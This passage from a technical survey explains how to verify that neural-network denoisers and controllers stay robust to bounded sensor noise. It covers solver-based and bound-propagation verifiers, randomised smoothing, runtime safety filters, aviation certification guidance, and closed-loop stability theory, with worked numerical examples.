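The property is also weaker than a Lipschitz limit, because h doesn't shrink with the perturbation. For example, if a denoiser rounds its estimate to the nearest multiple of 0.1, perturbations of up to 0.05 never change the estimate by more than 0.1, but a perturbation of one millionth can also change it by 0.1.

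Most verification tools work on boxes, in which each input has its own lower and upper limit. To prove the property for all of R, one can cut R into small boxes, enlarge each by e on every side, and bound the denoiser's output on each enlarged box. Both y and y + d then lie in the same enlarged box, so the property holds if no output range is wider than h. Many studies check only a box around each recorded reading, which takes far less computation but leaves the readings in between unchecked.

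### Exact answers from solvers

A complete verifier either proves the property or returns a perturbation that breaks it. One way to build such a verifier is to turn the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a number a between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, and outputs z. A switch s, which must be 0 or 1, describes the neuron exactly:

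- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a
- z ≤ us
- z ≤ a − l(1 − s)

These conditions force z = a when s = 1 and z = 0 when s = 0. The rest of the network is linear, so a standard solver can search for the input in the box that gives the largest or smallest output.

Satisfiability solvers such as Marabou search for an input that breaks the property. They assume that some neurons are on and others off, derive the consequences, and go back and try another combination when they reach a contradiction. For example, a solver could search for an output above 0.3 from the absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −0.1 and 0.3. If only the first neuron is on, the output is x, which is at most 0.3. If only the second is on, the output is −x, which is at most 0.1. If both are on or both are off, x must be 0, so the output is 0. No case gives an output above 0.3, which proves the limit.

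Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so Brau and colleagues conclude that it cannot run in real time on networks large enough to be of interest.

### Faster bounds from intervals and lines

Interval propagation avoids the case distinctions by computing a range for every neuron in turn. In the absolute-value network:

- x lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 0.3].
- −x lies in [−0.3, 0.1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 0.1].
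- The sum therefore lies in [0, 0.4].

The true range is [0, 0.3]. An output of 0.4 would require x to be 0.3 in the first neuron and −0.1 in the second, but both neurons read the same x, a constraint the intervals leave out.

Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in x. When the input a of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(a − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve. In the example, the upper lines are 0.75x + 0.075 for the first neuron and −0.25x + 0.075 for the second. Their sum is 0.5x + 0.15, which is at most 0.3 in the box, so the upper limit is now exact.

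The lower line can be any αa with α between 0 and 1. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, normally sets α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and α = 0 otherwise. This gives the lower line x for the first neuron and 0 for the second, so the computed lower limit on the output is −0.1. A variant called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient steps. Setting both to 0 gives the correct lower limit, 0.

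Linear bounds can overestimate a network's output range. The clipping denoiser y − ReLU(y − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) always returns a value in [−1, 1]. For readings between −2 and 2, interval bounds give an output range of [−3, 3], and linear bounds with the best possible slopes give [−1.25, 1.25].

Splitting the region makes the bounds exact. For readings between 0 and 2, the second neuron is always off, and the linear bounds give [0, 1]. By symmetry, the other half gives [−1, 0]. Splitting the absolute-value network's box at zero also makes its intervals exact, with [0, 0.1] for one half and [0, 0.3] for the other.

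The computation grows because each split multiplies the number of cases. Halving the range of every reading in a window of 448 creates more than 10¹³⁴ boxes. One can instead split on whether each neuron is on or off, but every undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Branch-and-bound methods reduce the work by dropping a case as soon as its relaxed bound meets the requirement. The tool α,β-CROWN does this with linear bounds, where β stands for multipliers that include the assumption that a neuron is on or off in the calculation. A smaller e leaves fewer neurons undecided, so proofs about small perturbations usually take less time.

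In practice, engineers combine methods. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a pipeline for a network with two hidden layers and 81 outputs that predicts stresses in aircraft parts from 216 load values. The test required the predictions to stay within set limits when the inputs changed by up to 5%. The pipeline first attacks each test point, then tries CROWN on the points where the attacks fail, and gives only those still undecided to a mixed-integer solver. The attacks found all the unstable points, about 45% of the 1,000 tested, and the solver proved that the remaining undecided points were stable.

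### A fuel sensor with a proved worst case

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) contains the clearest comparison of an attack, an exact solver and a relaxed bound on noisy sensor data. Its network estimates how much fuel an engine's injector has delivered, using a time series from one sensor and a single value from another. The network is a virtual sensor rather than a denoiser because it returns a different quantity from the one it reads, but like a denoiser, it outputs a number and its inputs carry ordinary measurement noise.

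The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons, because it must fit on an engine controller. Wong and colleagues allowed an error of 1% in each value of the time series and 0.1% in the second sensor, based on the noise they had observed. They then measured the average relative error on 1,000 test readings.

| Training | No added noise | Random noise | Attack | Exact worst case | Relaxed bound |
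|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 50.1% |
| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.8% |

Random noise raised the standard network's error by about two percentage points, while the worst noise of the same size raised it by 39. Training with random noise helped only moderately. The attack came close to the exact worst case for all three networks, which suggests that attacks can give reasonable estimates of the worst case for small networks like these. Exact verification took 15 to 20 minutes per network, or about a second per reading.

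Robust training uses the verifier to compute, for each training example, proved limits on the output under all permitted noise. It then reduces the squared distance between the correct value and whichever limit is further away. This cut the proved worst case by almost two thirds but made the network clearly less accurate under normal conditions. It also made the relaxed bound nearly exact, so a designer could do without the solver.

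Wong and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by applying robust training only to large injections, from 60 to 100% of the maximum, where errors matter more. In that range, the resulting network had a proved worst-case error of 10.69%, compared with 17.78% for the standard network, and an average error without added noise of 3%, compared with 2.7%. For injections below 20% of the maximum, its worst-case error was still 107%.

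These figures measure the error against the correct fuel quantity, which the property at the start of this section does not. But they are averages over the test readings, so the error on a single reading can be much larger, and the proof does not cover readings outside the test set.

### What randomised smoothing certifies for a number

Randomised smoothing works for networks too large for a solver. As Brau and colleagues describe it for classifiers, one adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. For a denoiser, one can return the average output instead:

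D̄(y) = the mean of D(y + z), where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

If D returns one number between a and b, the averaged denoiser has a Lipschitz constant of at most

(b − a)/(σ√(2π))

whatever the network inside looks like. For the valve denoiser tanh(100y), whose output lies between −1 and 1, averaging with σ = 0.3 lowers the maximum slope from 100 to 2.66 or less.

The limit applies to the exact mean, which a computer can only estimate from a finite number of runs. With 1,000 runs per reading, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees that the valve's estimate is within 0.12 of the true mean with 99.9% probability. A perturbation of 0.05 can move the true mean by at most 0.13. Two estimates can therefore differ by 0.38, mostly because of sampling error. Reducing the sampling error to 0.01 takes about 150,000 runs per reading.

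Taking the median of the outputs removes the need to know the limits a and b. If a perturbation's length is at most σ/2, the new median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs at the original reading. This guarantee is also probabilistic because it relies on sampling.

Smoothing can also certify performance over a whole control task. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, prove a lower bound on the reward a smoothed controller collects when an adversary perturbs its observations. Most earlier certificates of this kind concern the average reward, which can be high even if a few runs end badly. Li and colleagues use a measure that gives more weight to bad runs. Controllers trained to avoid risk generally had better certificates, but training them to be too cautious made the certificates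 worse. The experiments used simulated control tasks and a machine replacement problem, and the networks were controllers, not denoisers.

### The least noise that makes a controller fail

A proof about one reading does not show what happens after hundreds of slightly wrong commands. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) is an introduction to extending proofs from single networks to closed loops. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish and colleagues (2023) instead look for the smallest sensor noise that can drive a system into an unsafe state.

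Their method suits controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as "turn left" or "turn right". It builds a tree of possible futures:

1. At the current state, a verifier finds the least noise that would make the network choose each of the other actions. The action it would choose anyway needs no noise.
2. A simulator computes the state that follows each action.
3. The search continues from whichever unexplored state needs the least noise to reach, counting the largest noise at any step along the way.
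4. It stops at the first unsafe state.

The search tries paths that need less noise first, so no noise weaker than that behind the first failure it finds can cause a failure from that starting state within the chosen number of steps. If the search stops early, it still certifies that the noise level reached so far is safe.

Krish and colleagues applied the method to four simulated systems. The table gives the least noise they found, as a share of each variable's range.

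| System | Task | Least noise that causes failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | land a spacecraft on a pad | 0.1% |
| ACAS Xu | avoid another aircraft | 0.6% |
| Cart Pole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 1.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin | join a formation without colliding | 7.2% |

The paper's introduction describes the noise as below 1% of each variable's range, which is true of only the first two systems. For ACAS Xu, noise of 0.6% is an error of about 385 feet in the measured distance to the other aircraft.

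Failures generally required persistent noise. In the aircraft tasks, most failing runs needed false readings in over three quarters of the steps, and a single false reading was not enough to cause failure in any system. A bias or slow drift therefore seems a more plausible natural cause than an isolated spike, at least at these low noise levels.

The exact search also shows how much testing with attacks can overestimate the tolerable noise. On Cart Pole, the best of three published attacks first succeeded with noise of 1.65%, close to the proved minimum of 1.6%. The other two needed 13.2% and 14.7%. An engineer who had tried only those two would have overestimated the tolerable noise about eightfold.

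The guarantee covers one starting state at a time. Krish and colleagues used sampling and a statistical search to look for the most vulnerable starting state, but these methods can miss it. The proof also assumes that the simulator is correct and that the controller chooses from a fixed list of actions. When the researchers fed the false readings for the formation task to a version with continuous control, the aircraft came close to each other but did not collide.

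These controllers read the sensed state without a denoiser. If a denoiser is added, the controller must tolerate the total error of the denoiser's estimate, which is at most its error without the perturbation plus h. For example, if a controller tolerates errors of up to 1.5% and the denoiser is normally off by 1%, the perturbation may add only 0.5%.

### Verification while the system runs

Designers cannot know in advance which perturbation will occur, but the current reading is available during operation. GUARDIAN, a system by Rober and colleagues that uses a network to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway, runs the verifier at every control step.

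GUARDIAN first considers every image that differs from the received one by at most ε per pixel, one of which must be the true image. CROWN then computes a range that contains the network's estimates for all of these images. Finally, GUARDIAN widens this range at both ends by the largest error the network makes on unperturbed images. If CROWN's range for the sideways position is 8.2 to 8.9 metres and this error is at most 0.3 metres, the aircraft must be between 7.9 and 9.2 metres from the centre line.

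The second part is a safety filter, which either passes on the controller's command or replaces it. Before operation, a calculation called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the safe set, which contains all states from which some sequence of commands can keep the system safe against any permitted disturbance. During operation, the filter checks the command against every state in the verified range. If the command could take the system out of the safe set from any of those states, the filter replaces it with the command whose worst-case outcome is best.

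In the runway simulation, the attack that drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway failed against GUARDIAN. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the perturbed images, and all stayed on the runway. For about three metres, the verified range extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter then commanded a full right turn, the safe direction for every possible position.

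A second simulation used a vehicle that measures its distance to four landmarks, with errors of up to 0.05. When three of the landmarks lay roughly along a diagonal, the same measurement errors caused larger position errors in parts of the area. The verified ranges were wider there, so GUARDIAN kept the vehicle farther from the boundary. It kept all the sample paths safe, while a standard filter that treated the estimate as correct did not.

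The third simulation compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, another common way to enforce safety limits. Two of them were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third broke the safety limit. All three got worse when the permitted sensor error doubled, but GUARDIAN stayed safe.

Each step took 0.032 seconds in the runway test and 0.0042 seconds with the smaller network in the landmark test, on a desktop computer. For networks of this size, relaxed verification therefore fitted into control steps of 0.1 seconds, although Brau and colleagues consider it still too slow for real-time use. A gyroscope loop with 1,000 readings a second leaves only 0.001 seconds per step.

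The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The perturbation never exceeds ε, and the network's normal error never exceeds its stated limit.
- The model of the machine and its disturbances is correct, and the machine starts in a safe state.
- There is a single control input, or the system splits into parts with one input each.
- All the endangered states in the verified range require a push in the same direction.

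If the range reached both edges of the runway, steering right would be correct for some positions and wrong for others, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The filter has to check for this during operation. The limit on the network's normal error is harder to justify. Rober and colleagues propose determining it by calibration after training, but a finite set of images can't prove that the limit holds for all other images. The computation needed for reachability analysis also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

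*GUARDIAN* bounds the error of an estimator. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (2024) computes similar ranges for systems in which the network is the controller. Its observer computes upper and lower limits on the state that hold under bounded disturbances and measurement noise.

### Assumptions that the solver doesn't check

A certificate for perturbations up to e applies only when the error in every reading is within e, so its usefulness depends on the choice of e. Suppose a sensor has Gaussian noise and the designer sets e to three standard deviations. The noise in a single reading exceeds this limit 0.27% of the time, but about 70% of windows with 448 independent readings contain at least one that exceeds it, and the proof does not apply to those windows. Six standard deviations would cover all but about one window in a million. However, the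 larger e makes the proof harder and still doesn't cover faults such as a loose connector.

A box can also be too large, because it permits every combination of errors, including patterns a real sensor would almost never produce. A denoiser may fail the test because of one of these patterns.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Most verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, while the controller computes with a limited number of digits. In exact arithmetic, a network that adds 100,000,000 to a reading and then subtracts it returns the reading unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers of that size are 8 apart, so a reading of 3.9 comes out as 0 and a reading of 4.1 as 8. The network has amplified a difference of 0.2 fortyfold. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a proof still needs to include a margin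 for rounding or model the arithmetic of the actual device. Solvers also round, and they usually accept tiny violations of their constraints.

Proving the property at the start of this section shows only that the estimate is steady. A denoiser that always outputs zero has this property for every e and h. Adding requirements on the output itself can rule it out. For example, if all readings in a window are between 10 and 12 degrees per second, the estimate must be between 9 and 13. The same tools can check such requirements.

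Checking requirements of this kind has exposed faults. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports on a Marabou analysis of a collision-avoidance network. The analysis found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, as it should, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

### What aviation guidance and ISO/IEC standards ask for

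Certification of aircraft software relies partly on tests that execute every part of the program. Cofer, of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, points out that a neural network easily passes these coverage tests and that the tests can't detect unintended behaviour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also describes existing standards such as DO-178 as insufficient for systems developed from data. When that paper appeared in February 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was still developing its guidance with other organisations.

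EASA's learning assurance framework includes objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) count EASA's concept paper among the guidelines that advocate formal methods as a means of compliance. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined this approach in a joint project, ForMuLA, and EASA published the report in April 2023.

According to *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of the project report, formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key certification objectives. The project demonstrated these methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the network's output on the ground, so an error would not directly affect a flight. The report recommends no particular tool and concludes that the methods need further development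 before they can handle models with many inputs.

EASA had already launched another research project, MLEAP, in May 2022, and one of its tasks uses ForMuLA's results as input. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists three test cases for MLEAP, none of which is a sensor denoiser: speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and visual maintenance inspection.

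The industry committees SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 have been working on a certification standard with the number 6983. Cofer's outline of the 2023 draft asks developers to demonstrate three properties of a trained model:

- generalisation, which concerns new inputs between the training points
- stability, which concerns small disturbances around the training points
- robustness, which concerns inputs near the edge of the intended operating range

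This draft's "stability", which many machine-learning papers would call robustness, is closest to the property at the start of this section. The draft also requires evidence that the program on the aircraft preserves the properties of the trained model, so a proof about exact arithmetic would not be enough on its own.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 applies to neural networks in general. It sets out criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. It covers methods such as solvers, model checking, reachability analysis and abstract interpretation, the family that includes interval bounds.

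Cofer proposes starting with simple networks and excludes images for now. He considers certification feasible, even for the most critical functions, if the network has few sensor inputs and each is a single number with a known minimum and maximum. A denoiser that reads only the latest value from each of a gyroscope's three axes would qualify. One that reads the last 448 values from each axis has 1,344 inputs, which may be too many.

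## Does limited sensitivity keep the control loop stable?

Limited sensitivity does not keep the control loop stable by itself. A limit on sensitivity, such as a Lipschitz bound, stops a denoiser from overreacting to a disturbance. To keep an unstable machine under control, the denoiser must also react strongly enough and soon enough, and the bound ensures neither. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) makes the same point about learned controllers. A robustness guarantee for the network alone may not carry over to the loop, so one has to combine it with an analysis of the whole system.

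### A loop with one number

Suppose the state of a plant is a single number x, its distance from the desired value. Left alone, x grows by 10% at every step. The sensor adds noise n, the denoiser D estimates x, and the controller subtracts 0.6 times the estimate:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6D(x(t) + n(t))

For now, D uses only the latest reading y and returns zero when y is zero. Let s = D(y)/y be the share of the reading that D passes on. Without noise, the loop becomes

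x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6s) x(t)

The state shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, that is, if s lies between 1/6 and 3.5. The share s may change from step to step, as long as it stays within a closed range inside these limits. For example, if s stays between 0.2 and 3, the factor stays between −0.7 and 0.98, so x shrinks by at least 2% per step.

A Lipschitz limit of L keeps s between −L and L, so a limit below 3.5 rules out overreaction. But no Lipschitz limit, however small, keeps s above 1/6. For example, the always-zero denoiser is nonexpansive and has s = 0, yet x grows more than tenfold in 25 steps.

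Three denoisers from earlier sections behave quite differently in this loop:

- The valve denoiser tanh(4y) has a slope of 4 at zero, which is too steep. The state ends up jumping between about +0.17 and −0.17.
- Soft thresholding returns zero for all readings up to a threshold T. The state drifts away from zero until the controller notices, and settles at 1.2T.
- Clipping at ±1 limits the correction to 0.6. The loop returns to zero from any starting point within 6, but beyond 6 the plant's own growth of 0.1x exceeds the correction and the state runs away.

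A control loop's region of attraction is the set of starting points from which it returns to equilibrium. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) judge a neural controller by the size of this region because they consider it unlikely that such a controller stabilises a system from every starting point.

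A network's average accuracy is a poor predictor of whether the control loop will be stable. Soft thresholding with a small threshold T changes every reading by at most T, yet the state never settles at zero. In simulations with networks as controllers, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, also found that some networks with high test accuracy failed to stabilise the system. To address this, they designed the network to approximate a linear controller near the target, where that controller is known to work.

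### Less random error, more worst-case error

If s is constant, noise enters the loop as

x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6s) x(t) − 0.6s n(t)

The table gives the long-run variance of x under independent random noise, as a multiple of the noise variance. The last column gives the largest lasting error that noise can cause if it never exceeds e.

| s | Factor per step | Variance of x | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
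| 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 2.1e |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.5e |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.2e |
| 1.83 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.1e |
| 3 | −0.7 | 6.35 | 6.0e |

Reducing s from 1 to 0.5 almost halves the variance but raises the worst-case error from 1.2e to 1.5e. The worst noise in both cases is a constant bias. Halving s halves the push from this bias, from 0.6e to 0.3e per step, but cuts the net pull towards zero by more than half, from 0.5x to 0.2x, because the plant's own growth of 0.1x stays the same.

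A less sensitive denoiser can make a bias more harmful if the plant is unstable on its own, but it reduces the error the bias causes if the plant is stable. With 0.9 in place of 1.1, reducing s from 1 to 0.5 lowers the worst-case error from 0.86e to 0.75e, and s = 0 removes it.

Al Makdah and colleagues studied controllers that learn from an expert's demonstrations and have a limited Lipschitz constant. The sensor measures the whole state with a bounded error. In tests on a standard linear problem and a model of a wheeled robot, making the controllers more robust to these errors worsened their performance without them. The worked loop suggests that this trade-off depends on the plant and on the range of sensitivities. Between s = 0.5 and s = 1, a higher s makes x return to zero faster and lowers the worst-case error.

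A denoiser that only multiplies every reading by s is unnecessary, because the designer could change the controller's gain of 0.6 instead. A useful denoiser must treat small and large readings differently or use earlier readings. Using earlier readings usually adds delay.

### When the estimate comes late

A denoiser that returns each reading unchanged but d steps late has a Lipschitz constant of 1, even for whole sequences. In the worked loop it gives

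x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6x(t−d)

With a delay of one step, the loop is still stable, and its swings shrink by about 23% per step. With a delay of two steps, it is unstable, and the swings grow by 0.4% per step, doubling about every 165 steps.

A designer can make up for some delay by lowering the controller's gain. The range of gains that keep the loop stable narrows quickly, however:

| Delay in steps | Stable gains |
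|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.41 |
| 10 or more | none |

Below 0.1, the correction is weaker than the plant's own growth. An uncorrected deviation grows 2.6-fold in ten steps, after which no fixed gain can stabilise the loop.

The audio denoisers described earlier wait up to 23 milliseconds for a window to fill. This is 23 steps in a gyroscope loop with 1,000 readings a second, but less than a quarter of a step in a loop that issues ten commands a second. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how far the plant can drift during the wait. If a deviation grows by a few per cent, the window may be acceptable, but if it triples, a simple proportional controller like this one can't keep the loop stable. A controller that predicts the current state from past commands can tolerate more delay, provided its model is good.

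Delay can also undo the benefit of removing noise. The low-pass filter from the beginning, which adds 80% of its old output to 20% of the new reading, removes eight ninths of the power of independent noise. A test on recordings would show only this reduction. But in the worked loop, the filter raises the variance of x from 0.48 to 0.62 times the noise variance, and the worst-case error from 1.2e to about 4e. The loop is still stable, but the filter's lag makes it swing, and the remaining noise keeps the swings going.

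Ma and colleagues limit the error caused by outdated readings. To save communication, their controller receives a new measurement only when the state has moved far enough from the last one sent, and it uses the old value in between. Their stability proof uses the limit on the difference between the old and current values. Similarly, a designer might treat a denoiser's delay as an error and limit how much the signal can change during that delay.

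### The small-gain theorem

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal, where size is the square root of the sum of squares over time. By the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. A disturbance then shrinks each time it goes around the loop, so its total effect stays finite.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the worked loop, because the plant is unstable on its own and therefore has no finite gain. One can get around this by writing the denoiser as D(y) = y − R(y), where R(y) is the part it removes. The loop becomes

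x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.6R(x(t) + n(t)) − 0.6n(t)

Without R, this system is stable. Its gain from R's output to x is 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2, so the loop is stable if the gain of R is below 1/1.2, or 5/6. For a denoiser with constant s, R multiplies the reading by 1 − s, so the theorem guarantees stability for s between 1/6 and 11/6. The true upper limit is 3.5. The theorem's limit is conservative because it depends only on the size of R, not on whether R adds to the reading or subtracts from it.

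The designs from earlier sections don't guarantee that the gain of R is small enough for this loop. If D is nonexpansive, the gain of R can be as high as 2. If D is firmly nonexpansive, the gain is at most 1, which still allows a denoiser that always outputs zero.

However, if the denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, R is itself a network, so a designer can limit R directly. If R uses a window of readings, the bound has to cover whole sequences. A bound below 5/6 also means that at least a sixth of every disturbance gets through, so the denoiser can't remove any noise completely.

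For some plants, a limit on D alone is enough to guarantee stability. If x is multiplied by 0.3 instead of 1.1 at each step, it nearly vanishes within a few steps even without control. The gain from the denoiser's output to x is then 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so the loop is stable with any denoiser whose gain over whole sequences is at most 1. This includes a denoiser that always outputs zero and one that only delays its input, however long the delay.

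*Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) uses a similar argument for a controller learned from data that acts on noisy measurements. The loop is stable if the gain of the error between the learned and the original controller is below a limit that depends on the plant and the original controller. In the worked loop, where R takes the place of the error, this limit was 5/6.

Changing the controller's input is another way to satisfy the theorem. In *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024), a neural controller runs a model of the plant and responds only to the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the model is exact, this difference contains only disturbances and measurement noise, whatever the controller does. The network then has no feedback to destabilise, so any finite gain keeps the loop stable if the plant is stable. If the model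 is imperfect, the controller's commands affect the difference through the model error, and the product of the controller's gain and the model error's gain has to stay below 1. A denoiser placed on the difference signal would count as part of the controller and have to meet the same condition.

### Sectors, frequencies and energy

More precise methods take into account how the denoiser reacts, as well as how strongly. A sector bound places the graph of D between two straight lines through zero, with slopes m and M. This is the same as requiring

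(D(y) − my)(My − D(y)) ≥ 0

for every y. In the worked loop, any m above 1/6 and M below 3.5 are sufficient. The small-gain theorem gives the same range if one compares D with a better starting point. Writing D(y) as (11/6)y plus an error cancels the plant's own motion exactly, since 0.6 × 11/6 = 1.1. The gain from the error to x is then just 0.6, so the error may have a gain of up to 5/3, and s may range from 1/6 to 3.5.

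Sector bounds apply to functions of the latest reading, while integral quadratic constraints also cover components with memory. In Ma and colleagues' definition, the input and output of the uncertain component pass through a filter, and a weighted sum of products of the filter's outputs must never become negative. The filter allows different limits at different frequencies.

A one-step delay shows the advantage of comparing gains at each frequency. The removed part is R = y(t) − y(t−1), which is zero for a constant signal but twice as large as a signal that changes sign at every step, so its gain is 2. Multiplied by the loop's gain of 1.2, this gives 2.4, so the small-gain theorem can't prove stability. But the loop's gain is 1.2 only for constant signals, and it falls to 0.4 for signals that change sign at every step. The product of the two gains at the same frequency is at most 0.8, which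 proves that the loop is stable. With a two-step delay, the product reaches 1.2 for oscillations that repeat every six steps, so the proof fails, and the loop is in fact unstable.

The energy balance used earlier for the low-pass filter is a dissipativity argument, and it also works for whole loops. A storage function V measures the energy in the state, and a supply rate limits how much energy can enter at each step. For the worked loop with D(y) = y, one can choose V(x) = 2x² and show that

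2x(t+1)² − 2x(t)² ≤ 1.44n(t)² − x(t)²

The right side minus the left side is ½(x + 1.2n)², which can't be negative. Adding up the inequality over time gives

sum of x² ≤ 1.44 × (sum of n²) + 2x(0)²

so the loop amplifies noise by a factor of at most √1.44 = 1.2. The two sides of the first inequality are equal when x = −1.2n, which is exactly where a constant bias drives the loop.

Without noise, V decreases at every step until x reaches zero. A function with this property is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one proves stability without simulating every path, and for complicated systems the function can be a neural network.

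In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train such networks for systems whose next state may differ from the predicted one by up to δ. If V has Lipschitz constant L, this difference can raise V by at most Lδ, so V must fall by more than Lδ in the undisturbed system. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and docking a vehicle, their training methods increased the certified δ by up to 4.6 times. The Lipschitz limit in this study applies to the certificate, not to the controller or a denoiser.

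A sensor error of up to e can change the next state by at most 0.6e times the denoiser's Lipschitz constant. For D(y) = y, the constant is 1, so the bound is 0.6e. With V(x) = |x|, the undisturbed loop reduces V by 0.5|x| per step, so V keeps falling as long as |x| is above 1.2e. The Lipschitz constant only bounds the effect of sensor error, so the decrease in V that offsets this effect has to be shown separately.

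### A quadcopter controller just inside its limit

In *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, Gu and Kumar (2024) derived a Lipschitz limit from the requirements of a control loop and then made a network meet it. The network is a controller that adds a correction to the commands of a conventional controller, which already stabilises a simplified, linear model of the quadcopter. Like R in the worked loop, the network makes a limited change to something that works.

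In their proof, Gu and Kumar looked for one quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases for every correction with a Lipschitz constant of up to L. The proof allows the actual thrust and torques to differ from the commands by 5%. They increased L and the range of states step by step until they could find no such function. The largest permitted L was 1.2613, for tilt angles of up to 0.252 radians (about 14 degrees) and positions within 1.9 metres of the target.

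The trained network had a Lipschitz bound of 3.1519. Gu and Kumar multiplied the weights of its last layer by 0.4, which lowered the bound to 1.2608, just below the limit. This works because the last layer has no activation function, but it also reduces every correction to 40% of its trained size. In simulation, the network and the conventional controller together still reached a target 1.4 metres away faster than the conventional controller alone.

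The result depended on using LipSDP to compute the bound. Multiplying the largest row sums of the weight matrices, as an earlier study did, gave a bound of 2,920. The two bounds measure size differently, but a designer with only the larger one would have had to shrink the network's corrections to almost nothing.

The permitted limit may be lower than necessary. The proof requires only that each of the 12 state variables affects each of the four motors with a slope between −L and L. A network whose 48 slopes all equal L meets this condition but has a sensitivity of 6.9L, so the proof also covers many networks that exceed the limit. The limit also depends on the choice of units, as any single constant does when the inputs are different kinds of quantities.

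The controller in Gu and Kumar's simulations receives the exact state, with no sensor noise. Their proof could probably be adapted to a denoiser that reads the latest value of every state variable. If a linear controller multiplies its input by K, replacing the measurement y with the denoised value y − R(y) adds −K R(y) to the command. This term could replace the network's correction in the proof, but it would have to meet the same Lipschitz limit and be zero at the target.

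### Certifying a larger region for a pendulum

How much a proof covers also depends on the method. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) compared two methods on a simulated pendulum that a neural controller has to balance upright. The motor is barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontally, and the disturbance can reach 10% of the maximum torque.

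The first method replaces each nonlinear part with quadratic constraints, such as a sector around the sine function in the pendulum's equation. The second uses α,β-CROWN to check the actual functions on small boxes. Both are meant to prove that the pendulum never leaves a region of angles and speeds, and that the energy of its deviations is limited. The table gives the area of the certified region and the computing time, including training.

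| Method | Area (rad × rad/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, storage function and controller trained together | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

With the same controller and storage function, α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times as large as the quadratic constraints did, so the constraints had failed to certify most of a region in which the loop was safe. In a second test, where the torque on the pendulum could differ from the command by 25%, the region was 7.6 times as large. An attack on the jointly trained system in the first test found no violation within an area of 13.1, so the certified area of 12.5 was close to the most that any method could have proved for that storage function.

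The region is a more useful guide to safety here than the energy limit, which allows deviations up to 100 times as large as the disturbance. Under that limit, a constant disturbance of 0.075 newton metres, the largest permitted, could cause a typical deviation of 7.5 in the combined measure of angle and speed, so the limit is far too loose to be useful.

The disturbance acts on the motor, while the controller receives the exact angle and speed. The controller is also small, with two memory values and eight neurons. A denoiser with a long window would add many values to the state of the loop, which could give α,β-CROWN too many boxes to check.

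### Predicting a reactor and estimating hidden states

In predictive control, the network is a model of the plant. The controller uses it to compare possible commands and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the model reacts too strongly to small changes, the controller may pick a command for a predicted improvement that doesn't exist.

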